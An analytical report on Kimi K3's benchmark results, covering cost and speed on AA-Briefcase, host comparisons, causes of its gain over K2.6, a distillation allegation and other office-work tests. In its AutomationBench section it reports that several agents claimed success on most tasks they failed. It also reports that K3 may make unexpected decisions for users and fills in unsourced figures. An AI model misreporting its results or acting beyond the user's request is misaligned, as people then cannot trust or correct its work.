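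A new estimate of the cache share is the most likely explanation. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days on sale and brought it back on 1 July, so there was little chance to measure its typical caching before the June article. Fable 5 wrote 139,000 tokens per task in June, which cost $6.95. If its output stayed the same, the cost of reading fell from at least $24 to about $15. As an illustration, raising the estimated cache share from 87 percent in June to 95 percent in July would lower the cost by roughly that much.

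Costs on the Intelligence Index moved in a similar way. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 at $3.25 per Index task in mid-June, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave $2.75 in July, and Artificial Analysis gave $3.14 in September. Opus 4.8 went from $1.78 in mid-June to about $1.97 at the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, and was back at $1.80 when K3 came out. A 10 percent difference between two models' costs is therefore weak evidence that one costs more. K3's cost was 28 percent higher than Opus 4.8's, a more substantial difference, but that figure depends on the estimated share of K3's input that came from the cache. If that share had been 99 percent, K3 would have cost only about 3 percent more.

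Gigazine reported a cost of $14.43 per task for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 had the same list prices as K3 and scored 155 points lower. Sonnet 5 also takes many small steps. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that, with max effort, the model took about three times as many turns on AA-Briefcase as earlier Anthropic models.

Artificial Analysis used standard prices to calculate Sonnet 5's cost of $14.43 per task, but few customers would have paid that much in July because Anthropic was selling the model for a third less until 1 September. If the discount also applied to cached text, a task cost about $9.62, less than with K3. List prices suit a lasting comparison, though someone choosing a model that month would have needed the discounted ones.

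The articles from July give no AA-Briefcase cost for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was very probably cheaper than K3. It has the same input and cache prices as Opus 4.8, and it took 50 turns. If its input cost as much per turn as Opus 4.8's, that input came to about $4.65 per task. Its output costs $30 per million tokens, so it would have had to write nearly 200,000 tokens per task to reach K3's total. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the most at the June launch, averaged 146,000, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer output tokens than most models of similar ability.

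K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, cost about a tenth as much per task. K2.6 wrote 42,000 tokens per task at $4 per million, which comes to $0.17 for output. K3 wrote almost three times as many tokens at almost four times the price per token, and it also had a longer conversation to reread at each turn.

In September, Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Claude Fable 5.1 by 75 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that this saved about $1.40 on an Index task that would otherwise have cost $5.16. If Moonshot had made the same cut to K3's cached input price, K3's cost on AA-Briefcase would have fallen by about $4.40, more than if all its output had been free.

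### How the firm estimates time

A week after the June launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) described how it estimates the time per task:

time = output tokens / output speed + time spent running tools

In the example given, Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which took 25.5 minutes. Running its commands took another 3.1 minutes. The total of 28.6 minutes matches the published 28.5, allowing for rounding.

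The formula used for Fable 5 leaves out the pause between each request and the model's first token. On Moonshot's servers, this pause averaged about five seconds in November, which would add about seven minutes over 83 turns. K3's pauses in July may have been shorter or longer, but a user would probably have waited more than 56.4 minutes.

Artificial Analysis now counts this pause. Its speed figures have covered the full duration of each request since 3 November, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. They also include agent tasks with several turns. The headline speed in July was a median over 72 hours for single prompts of 10,000 tokens, a much lighter load than a conversation of 250,000 tokens.

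### Rebuilding the 56.4 minutes

The July article doesn't give K3's speed or tool time. If K3's tools ran for three minutes per task, like Fable 5's, it wrote 120,000 tokens in the remaining 53.4 minutes, or about 37 per second. If tools instead took about 12 percent of the total time, the share the firm found in June, K3's speed was about 40 tokens per second.

That is far below the 62 tokens per second that the blogger found on the firm's website around 19 July. Most speeds from later months are closer to 37. Artificial Analysis' measurements for the end of July and November come from an article by DeepInfra, a company that sells access to K3. The times in this table assume 120,000 output tokens and three minutes of tool use.

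| Date | Tokens per second on Moonshot's servers | Estimated time per AA-Briefcase task |
|---|---|---|
| About 19 July | 62 | 35 minutes |
| 21 July (implied) | 37 | 56 minutes |
| End of July | 32 | 66 minutes |
| October | 38 | 56 minutes |
| 17 November | 47 | 46 minutes |

Heavy demand could explain the fall in July. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of the launch, and a three-day median would have dropped as busier days replaced the first ones. If so, the time of "nearly an hour" was due as much to heavy demand on the service as to the model's own slowness.

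Demand can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 has the opposite discrepancy. Gigazine gave its time as 24.3 minutes, which implies about 99 tokens per second after allowing for 126,000 output tokens and three minutes of tool use, but the blogger found only 57 on the website. The firm may have used different speed measurements for AA-Briefcase from the ones it displayed. At the displayed speeds, K3 would have taken about 35 minutes and Opus 4.8 about 40.

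The blogger's experience fits the slower estimate better. K3 felt "very slow" at first in Claude Code, despite the favourable speed on the website, but after an hour the blogger had stopped noticing the delay. The requests went through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, which may have caused the delay.

Taken at face value, K3's time was among the longest on the test:

| Model | Minutes per task |
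|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.5 |

Fable 5's time per task had fallen from 28.5 minutes in June. If it was still writing 139,000 tokens per task, its speed had risen from 91 to about 117 tokens per second. The drop in time, like the drop in cost, probably came from a change in the service rather than in how Fable 5 worked.

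Artificial Analysis attributed K3's long time per task to its many turns, its greater output and the low speed of Moonshot's API. K3 took longer than Fable 5 mainly because of the low speed, since it wrote less than Fable 5 did. Its longer time than K2.6 was due more to its greater output than to its speed, because K3 would still have needed about 36 minutes per task at K2.6's implied speed of about 61 tokens per second.

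Whether an hour is too long depends on how people use the model. Someone who hands over a task before lunch may not care whether the draft takes 25 minutes or 56. The wait matters more when the first draft isn't what the user asked for and has to be sent back, because three rounds would take most of an afternoon.

### Other hosts ran K3 faster

*Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, an October comparison by Artificial Analysis, covered 17 services offering K3 after Moonshot had released the weights. Moonshot's own service was the slowest, at 38 tokens per second. The fastest, from a company called Inco, produced 473.

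By 17 November, nine hosts remained in the figures DeepInfra reprinted. The table below shows five of them. The accuracy column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and compares each host's results on three short tests with those of Moonshot's own service. The times are again based on an assumed 120,000 output tokens and three minutes of tool use.

| Host | Tokens per second | Estimated time per AA-Briefcase task | Accuracy relative to Moonshot |
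|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 228 | 12 minutes | 100% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 165 | 15 minutes | 99% |
| Databricks | 117 | 20 minutes | 95% |
| Makora | 81 | 28 minutes | 99% |
| Moonshot | 47 | 46 minutes | 100% |

These estimates are for November, when the rush after the launch was over. They still show that K3 didn't have to take an hour. Hosted by Nebius or Amazon, it would have finished sooner than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 did in July, with little or no loss of accuracy.

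Databricks is less suitable for AA-Briefcase than its speed suggests. It limits a request to 205,000 tokens, and K3 probably read more than that in an average turn. The harness would have had to summarise the conversation repeatedly, at the risk of losing details. Providers also differed in reliability. In November, 8.8 percent of the firm's requests to Moonshot's service failed, compared with 2.6 percent at Nebius and none at Amazon. An agent that makes 83 requests per task would often encounter such failures, and each retry takes extra time.

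Other hosts offered much smaller savings in money than in time. Most charged the same as Moonshot. DeepInfra charged 5 percent less, which would lower the cost of an AA-Briefcase task to about $10.04 if its caching worked as well as Moonshot's.

Makora's prices show why an average price can mislead. It charged $1 for new input instead of $3, but $0.50 for cached input instead of $0.30. Makora was the cheapest of the nine hosts by Artificial Analysis' blended price, which assumes that seven of every ten tokens are cached input, two are new input and one is output. But on AA-Briefcase, by the reconstruction above, K3 read about 20 cached tokens for each new one, so a task at Makora would have cost about $12.54, nearly two dollars more than at Moonshot.

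Hosts with the same token prices can charge different amounts for the same task. In October an Index task apparently cost $1.81 at Nebius, $2.00 at Moonshot, $3.48 at Modal and $4.14 at Parasail. All four had the same token prices in November. If they also did in October, the costs must have differed mainly because the hosts served different shares of the input from cache. A buyer with long agent jobs should therefore run a few and check the bill before choosing a host by its price list.

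### What K3.1 Pro changed

On 23 October, Moonshot replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro as its leading model and cut the price of every type of token by a third, to $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. At these prices, an AA-Briefcase task with K3's token counts would have cost about $7.05.

But at K3.1 Pro's launch, the firm put its cost at $2.11 per Intelligence Index task, slightly above K3's October figure of about $2.00. Since K3.1 Pro's tokens were a third cheaper, it must have used roughly 60 percent more of them than K3. Customers got better results for about the same money per task. The firm has given no AA-Briefcase cost for K3.1 Pro in writing.

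Moonshot also began selling a High Speed version of K3.1 Pro. On the Index version used in November, Artificial Analysis estimated that the ordinary model took 38.6 minutes and cost $3.68 per task, while the High Speed version took 16.3 minutes and cost $4.42. The faster version cut the wait by more than half for 20 percent more money. This is further evidence that the long waits for Moonshot's models were due in large part to how the company ran them.

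### Score, cost and time together

Until 24 July, only Fable 5 scored higher than K3. It led by 31 points and cost twice as much. Customers who could wait an hour and didn't need Fable 5's small advantage had good reason to choose K3, despite its cost.

Opus 4.8 was faster than K3 and cost $2.31 less per task, but scored 196 points lower. If checking drafts costs an employer $60 an hour, $2.31 pays for a little over two minutes of it, so K3 was worth the extra money if its better drafts saved more time than that. For the cheapest acceptable draft, GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, was a better alternative to K3 than Opus 4.8. In June it had cost less than a quarter as much as Opus 4.8, though K3 would be expected to beat it about 84 percent of the time.

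K3's position changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place and came with five effort settings. The figures below cover Opus 5's top three settings and, for comparison, the older models, whose scores are from 21 July.

| Model | AA-Briefcase Elo | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1720 | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | 1693 | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
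| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1606 | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | $22.30 | 22.9 | 67 |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | $10.57 | 56.4 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1347 | $8.26 | 24.3 | 55 |

At high effort, Opus 5 scored 63 points more than K3, cost 16 cents less and finished in less than half the time. Artificial Analysis compared Opus 5 at this setting with Fable 5, which Opus 5 beat at less than half the cost, but didn't mention K3.

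These cost estimates change so much from month to month that the 16-cent difference is not meaningful, and the two models are best treated as equally expensive. The 63-point difference corresponds to an expected win rate of about 59 percent for the higher-scoring model. The difference in time was large in July but the easiest to remove, because K3's weights were released three days later and other hosts eventually ran it fast enough to finish in less than Opus 5's 25.7 minutes. Customers who used Moonshot's own service did not get this speedup, so Opus 5 at high effort was the better choice for them unless they had a reason other than performance to prefer K3.

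Gigazine's article appeared on 23 July, one day before this comparison became possible. It also attributes a conclusion about K3 to Artificial Analysis that isn't in the text of the firm's article. Artificial Analysis's article reports the scores, cost and time, gives reasons for the cost and time, and leaves readers to decide whether K3 is worth the money.

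## What could explain the gain over Kimi K2.6

Kimi K3 scored 1543 on AA-Briefcase in July 2026, 727 points more than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. On the standard Elo scale, K3 should win about 98 percent of its matches against K2.6. No published experiment isolates the cause, and the two models differ in several ways. The best-supported explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 to keep working productively on long tasks. K3's larger size probably helped too. A White House adviser's claim that Moonshot copied Claude Fable 5 is unproven.

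| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase Elo, 21 July | 816 | 1543 |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Output tokens per task | 42,000 | 120,000 |
| Turns per task | 54 | 83 |

The exact size of the gain is uncertain because small changes in a very high win rate change the rating a lot. A win rate of 97 percent corresponds to a gap of about 604 points, which is already very large, and 99 percent to about 798.

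The test is unlikely to explain the gain, because Artificial Analysis ran both models in the same harness and reported their ratings on the same day. Artificial Analysis noted at K3's launch that both models accept images, so K2.6 could also have inspected its slides.

### Size

The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation a model does for each token. K3 has about 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2.6 and wrote nearly three times as many tokens per task, so it did roughly nine times as much computation to write its output.

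Larger models tend to know more and do better on hard problems. K3 recalled more facts than K2.6 on AA-Omniscience, but recall matters less on AA-Briefcase, where most of the facts are in the supplied files.

A model can also score far above K2.6 without being larger. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, a quarter fewer than K2.6, but Artificial Analysis gave it an AA-Briefcase score of 1254 on 24 July. That is 438 points above K2.6, which equals 60 percent of K3's gain over K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 but scored lower on the July Intelligence Index, with 44 against 51.

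The comparison shows that K2.6 was weak on this test for its size, so Moonshot had room to improve the score without building a larger model. It doesn't show how K3 would have done with only a trillion parameters, because the models compared come from different companies and had different training.

In its launch post, Moonshot reported that K3 gained about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of training computation as Kimi K2, the first model in the previous series. It credited changes to the model's design and better data and training methods. Since the figure covers all of these, readers can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the training.

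### A longer context window

An agent with hundreds of files to search may read about the board's ten-slide limit in a chat thread at turn 8 but not build the slides until turn 70. A longer context window makes it less likely that the limit has been lost in a summary of earlier turns by then.

K3 read nearly 250,000 tokens in an average turn, according to the estimate based on its costs. If its conversations grew steadily, they ended at about 500,000 tokens, twice K2.6's context limit. K2.6 would have had to summarise a conversation of that length at least once.

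However, K2.6 took fewer turns. If its conversations had grown as fast as K3's, by about 6,000 tokens per turn, they would have filled its context window around turn 43 of 54. They probably grew more slowly, because K2.6 wrote about half as much per turn. The shorter window may therefore have affected only the end of a typical run, or only the longest tasks.

Moonshot's own results on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for obscure facts, are further evidence against a large effect. K3 scored 91.2 when the software shortened the conversation at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with the full million-token window and no shortening. BrowseComp asks for a short answer, so losing a detail may do less harm than it would in a long report. Still, the result suggests that K3 could work well without most of its window.

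K3's design lets it process long conversations with less memory and computation. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, the model stores a key and a value for every token it has read. The key works like an index entry, and the value is the information filed under it. The model compares each new token with all the stored keys, so memory and computation grow with the length of the conversation.

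K3 uses a different method, Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of its 93 layers. Each unit in these layers keeps a single matrix of fixed size, S, however long the conversation is. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the update for each new token, which can be written in two steps:

F = decayed copy of S

new S = F + β × k × (v − Fᵀk)ᵀ

Here k and v are the new token's key and value. Fᵀk is the value the matrix already returns for that key, so the layer writes only the difference between the old value and the new one. β, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of that difference the layer writes. The decay makes room by fading each row's old contents at its own rate.

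A fixed-size matrix can't return every exact detail from far back in a conversation, such as a price in an email hundreds of pages earlier. K3 therefore uses full attention in the other 24 layers, which keep a compressed record of every token. According to codepointer's figures, a million-token conversation needs about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 107 if all 93 layers kept such a record. The lower memory use makes it more practical to train and run K3 on long projects, but it isn't evidence that K3 analyses the files better.

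### More work per task

The best evidence that effort affects the score comes from Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis ran at five effort settings on the same tasks.

| Effort setting | AA-Briefcase Elo | Gain over the previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1223 | |
| Medium | 1470 | 247 |
| High | 1606 | 136 |
| Xhigh | 1693 | 87 |
| Max | 1720 | 27 |

Opus 5 scores 497 points higher at max effort than at low effort, so at max effort it should win about 95 percent of its matches against itself at low effort. Differences in size or training between models can't explain this rise, because only the effort setting changed. An effect of that size would account for two-thirds of K3's gain over K2.6.

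Subtracting 497 from 727 doesn't give the part of the gain due to other factors, because K2.6 wasn't K3 at a low setting and might have used extra turns badly. Opus 5 at low effort also scored 407 points more than K2.6, so a model can do far better than K2.6 even at a low effort setting. Most of the benefit of higher effort came from the first steps up, and it isn't clear which effort level K2.6 was comparable to.

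Long runs alone don't guarantee a high score. At the test's launch in June, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 146,000 output tokens and about 88 turns per task, both more than K3 later averaged. It still scored about 720 points below Claude Fable 5, a gap almost as large as the one between K3 and K2.6. Artificial Analysis found no strong correlation between turns and scores across models.

The results for Opus 5 and Gemini are compatible. More effort can help a model that can use it well, while a weaker model may spend the same effort running calculations on the wrong file. Gemini made about 60 tool calls per task to run scripts or calculations, so its low score wasn't due to a lack of activity.

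K3 also scored 13 points higher than K2.6 on the July Intelligence Index while using fewer output tokens (about 132 million, compared with 166 million). Most of those tests needed less searching through files than AA-Briefcase does, but the result rules out more reasoning as the only difference between the two models. K3 achieved more per token, and on AA-Briefcase it also used more tokens than K2.6.

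K3's score at low effort would be more useful than Opus 5's. Artificial Analysis gives K3 a score of 1496 at max effort on the current version of AA-Briefcase, close to the rough estimate of 1476 from the July results. It gives no score at low effort, though it has probably measured one, because K3 has a low-effort score on the Intelligence Index, which now includes AA-Briefcase. If K3 at low effort wrote about as much as K2.6 and scored far higher, extra work could explain only a small part of the gain. If its score fell close to K2.6's, effort would look much more important.

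### Training on long tasks

Moonshot's launch post describes K3's office skills in much more detail than the training behind them. It shows industry reports, slides and dashboards, and reports gains on in-house tests based on recurring problems in users' work with agents. It doesn't describe any training on spreadsheets, memos or slide decks.

Under the limitations in its post, Moonshot wrote that it had put particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training, and that K3 may therefore make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous. This could be a serious problem in a real office, but it may have helped K3 on AA-Briefcase, where the agent can't ask questions.

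Moonshot also used reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, according to the abstract of its technical report, published on 27 July. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The agent training included runs of up to a million tokens in sandboxes that kept their files and state. Moonshot used 51 million of these sandboxes, according to codepointer.

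This resembles the conditions of AA-Briefcase, and it could have taught K3 to work for longer and to use the extra turns well. More work per task and better training are therefore compatible explanations, since the training may have led K3 to do more work.

Comparing K3 with its successor, K3.1 Pro, which had further training, gives a rough idea of how much training can improve performance. On the current version of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis rates K3.1 Pro 176 points above K3, which implies that it would beat K3 about 73 percent of the time. Model size is largely ruled out as an explanation for this gap, but greater effort could still explain some of it, because K3.1 Pro apparently used about 60 percent more tokens than K3 on the Intelligence Index.

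The technical report gives an AA-Briefcase result. Tabbit's *Technical report offers many numbers, but cross-harness ranking is unsafe* (2026), a review by a browser company, lists scores for K3 and Fable 5 in the version of 7 August that match those in Moonshot's official description of K3. Moonshot copied those scores from Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm the July result. Tabbit doesn't list K2.6 among the models in the report's main table either.

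### The allegation that Moonshot copied Claude

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using a rival's model to build K3. He wrote on X that the government had information that the company had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026).

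Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many requests, saves its answers and trains the student to produce similar ones, all without needing the teacher's weights. For office work, the developer could save whole runs, including the files the teacher opened, the figures it compared and the report it wrote. A student trained on thousands of these runs might learn to look for a corrected sales figure before starting a forecast.

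Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Kratsios called this legitimate but objected to large-scale, covert distillation of American companies' technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other officials similarly alleged intellectual property theft.

Moonshot's technical report also uses the word distillation, but for training K3 with Moonshot's own models as teachers. This is not an admission that the company copied Claude. According to ArXivIQ's summary of the report, Moonshot trained specialised versions of K3 for different kinds of task at three effort levels, then combined their skills in a single model. That model wrote its own answers, and Moonshot rewarded it according to how the specialised versions rated them.

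The quoted accusation leaves out what information the government had and how it got it. According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Access to those servers might help explain how Moonshot could train such a large model, but it wouldn't show that the training data came from Claude.

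Agreement among several officials adds little if they all relied on the same information. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying on the day of the accusation that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. His comment is not evidence for or against the claim about Fable 5.

*White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026) reported on the accusation four days before the weights were due, and Moonshot had not responded by then. The abstract of the technical report, released the same day as the weights, doesn't address the accusation.

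The timing makes it hard to attribute most of K3's ability to Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for most of June, so ordinary customers had access to it for only about 18 days before K3's release. That is far too little time to collect its answers and then train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch.

The dates count against the strongest version of the accusation, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in the final stage of training, which can take much less time and can have a large effect on how an agent works. The company could also have collected answers from older Claude models over a longer period, or had access to Fable 5 by another route.

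K3's near-tie with Fable 5 on analytical quality doesn't settle the question. Two models can get the same rating for very different reports. For example, both might win by stating their assumptions clearly, even if neither learned this from the other.

Even much more specific similarities can be inconclusive. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Using forty answers, Parikh picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 percent of cases. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, but Parikh cautioned that this did not show that one came from the other.

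Better evidence would be Anthropic's records of large numbers of requests from accounts linked to Moonshot, and signs that Claude's answers had entered K3's training data. Even that would not show how many of the 727 points came from copying. To find out, Moonshot would have to repeat the relevant part of K3's training without Claude's answers and test both versions on AA-Briefcase.

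## Evidence from other tests and from users

Kimi K3 was also among the leading models on most other tests of office work in July 2026. It came third on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, and first on AutomationBench-AA, which covers work in business software. These tests use different tasks and marking methods, so they help show whether K3 was good at office work in general or just suited to AA-Briefcase.

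### Tasks from 44 occupations

GDPval-AA uses 220 tasks from nine industries that OpenAI published. As on AA-Briefcase, the agent works in Stirrup and hands in files, but it can also browse the web. Judge models then compare two agents' work without being told which model produced each piece, and there are no pass-or-fail checks.

Artificial Analysis published K3's rating on 17 July, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave GPT-5.6 Sol's rating. The two tests use different scales, so only the gaps between scores in the same column are meaningful.

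| Model | GDPval-AA v2 | AA-Briefcase, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1760 | 1574 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1743 | 1501 |
| Kimi K3 | 1668 | 1543 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1600 | 1347 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1190 | 816 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on both tests, but by much less on GDPval-AA. Its 68-point lead there implies a win rate of about 60 percent, compared with 76 percent on AA-Briefcase. K3 had a small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase but trailed it by 75 points on GDPval-AA, which implies a win rate of 39 percent.

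The lack of checks could explain why the models rank in a different order. On AA-Briefcase, K3 passed far more checks than GPT-5.6 Sol but lost to it on presentation. A test that relies only on comparisons gives K3 less credit for correct details and GPT-5.6 Sol more credit for attractive files. The tasks also differ, so this is only the most likely explanation.

GDPval-AA also has a human baseline, rated 1000, which AA-Briefcase lacks. On the standard Elo scale, K3 should beat the human work about 98 percent of the time. This result is not decisive, because Kimi K2.6 should also beat the human work 75 percent of the time, yet it did badly on AA-Briefcase. The judges were models rather than clients, and the tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them.

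### Work in business software

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software lets business applications exchange data. In the test, an agent has to change records and send messages in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must record a sale to Meridian Corp and email the right team about it. The customer database contains three companies with similar names. The spreadsheet of exchange rates has an outdated row, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email that the request doesn't mention.

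When the agent stops, a program makes six checks of the applications in this case. Three confirm that the agent marked the correct sale as won, emailed the executive team with the right amount, and alerted the support team to an open complaint. The other three confirm that it didn't email any of three wrong teams.

AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test, has 657 private tasks. The tasks have objectives, which the agent must complete, and guardrails, which it must not break. A task's score is the share of objectives the agent completed, or zero if it broke any guardrail.

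K3 scored 53 percent on AutomationBench-AA on 17 July, the highest score at the time. Eleven days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) had reported 48.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 48.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored 42.1 percent, and GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model on the test, scored 27.8 percent.

A program marks the work, so K3 can't have benefited from a judge's preference for long or polished answers. However, its lead over Fable 5 may be partly due to Anthropic's safety filter, which passed about 18 percent of Fable 5's tasks to Opus 4.8. The firm thought this probably explained why Fable 5 scored barely higher than Opus 4.8.

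AutomationBench-AA tests rather different skills from AA-Briefcase. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came third on it at launch with 42.6 percent, but was about 720 points behind Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase. K3's strong results on both are therefore better evidence of broad ability than strong results on two similar tests would be.

K3's first place didn't last. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* had Google's Gemini 4 Neon in the lead with 79.3 percent.

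### Why Moonshot reported 30.8 percent

K3 also came first on AutomationBench in Moonshot's own results, but with a score of only 30.8 percent. That score differs so much from Artificial Analysis's because the two companies used different tasks and scoring rules.

Moonshot says in its launch post that it ran the 600 public tasks and otherwise followed Zapier's official setup. Under the official rule, an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every check. *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on training agents for business software, describes the same rule for the public tasks and defines the score as the number of fully completed tasks divided by 600.

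The Meridian example shows how far apart the two rules can be:

| What the agent does | Official score | Artificial Analysis's score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all three objectives and emails no wrong team | 100% | 100% |
| Forgets to alert the support team but does the rest correctly | 0% | 67% |
| Completes all three objectives but also emails a wrong team | 0% | 0% |

The choice of tasks probably raised K3's score. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) report using extra techniques to make the private tasks harder, so K3 should have found Moonshot's public tasks easier. The stricter scoring rule therefore very likely accounts for the whole drop from 53 to 30.8 percent, and its effect may have been larger than the drop.

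K3's lead was also smaller in Moonshot's results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29.7 percent, Fable 5 29.1 percent and Opus 4.8 27.2 percent. K3 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about seven tasks out of 600. Zapier reports that scores typically vary by up to 1 percent between runs, and a different set of 600 tasks could easily change them by more, so K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are best treated as tied.

For a business that wants to leave an agent unattended, 30.8 percent is the more useful figure, because someone has to find and finish the other 69 percent of jobs. The agent's own report may not show which jobs those are. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72 percent of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 percent. Their paper predates K3, which may do better or worse.

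### Spreadsheets

Moonshot, K3's developer, also reported that K3 scored 34.8 on SpreadsheetBench 2, a test of spreadsheet work. Fable 5 scored 34.7, too small a difference to be meaningful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 31.6. Moonshot ran K3 and the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is partly a comparison of harnesses.

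Moonshot's official description of K3 includes a test on which the model scored lower than Fable 5. On OfficeQA Pro, where the agent answers questions from PDFs it receives only as images, K3 scored 63.3 and Fable 5 scored 69.9.

*MBABench-2.0*, an October 2026 paper on financial spreadsheets, examined the spreadsheets K3 produced when it ran in Codex. K3 separated inputs, calculations and outputs cleanly, added working links to every sheet, and described its rounding accurately. But it often typed results into summary sheets as fixed numbers, and it used assumptions without giving a source.

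Using fixed numbers in place of formulas is a serious fault in a financial model. If a colleague corrects the sales forecast, a profit formula updates but a typed profit figure does not, so a spreadsheet that was correct when K3 submitted it can become wrong after the first edit. AA-Briefcase could miss this fault unless a check requires live formulas and the judge can see them in the converted file.

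*MBABench-2.0* also found that K3 usually didn't freeze the headings on very wide or long sheets, so they scroll out of view, and that it once removed frozen headings already in the input file. This fits K3's weaker presentation rating on AA-Briefcase.

### Facts from memory

K3's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for Kimi K2.6. The increase looks alarming, but the rate counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and K3 had fewer of those. Combined with the accuracy figures from Artificial Analysis, the rates give these approximate results:

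| Out of 100 questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong | 26 | 28 |
| Declined | 41 | 26 |

K3 gave only slightly more wrong answers than K2.6. Its rate rose mainly because it declined to answer far less often. When K3 answered, it was wrong about 37 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for K2.6.

For memos and reports, though, it matters a great deal whether a model flags missing information or guesses. If K3 fills in a plausible growth rate in a market report instead of leaving a gap for someone to look up, the guess may reach the board. The same tendency could explain K3's unsourced assumptions in financial spreadsheets, and users can partly counter it by requiring a source for every figure.

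### Results from other organisations

Moonshot's official description includes K3's scores from several outside testers. Mercor's APEX-Agents tests long tasks in professional services such as consulting. CorpFin, Finance Agent and Legal Research Bench are tests by Vals AI. Harvey LAB-AA is Artificial Analysis's legal test, scored here by the share of criteria passed.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
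|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 41.0 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| CorpFin v2 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 94.6 | 93.6 | 87.2 | 91.1 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all five tests that Moonshot listed, GPT-5.6 Sol on four and Fable 5 on one. This is close to the order on AA-Briefcase, though several of the gaps are too small to matter. The agreement is also weaker evidence because Moonshot chose which tests to list. Its list omits the Remote Labor Index, for example, which gives agents real freelance projects.

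Independent researchers reached less favourable results. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, ranked K3 fourth of nine models, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in that order. K3 averaged 6.98 for scientific accuracy, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 8.12. K3 had passed more checks than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, so its advantage in correctness doesn't seem to extend to scientific work.

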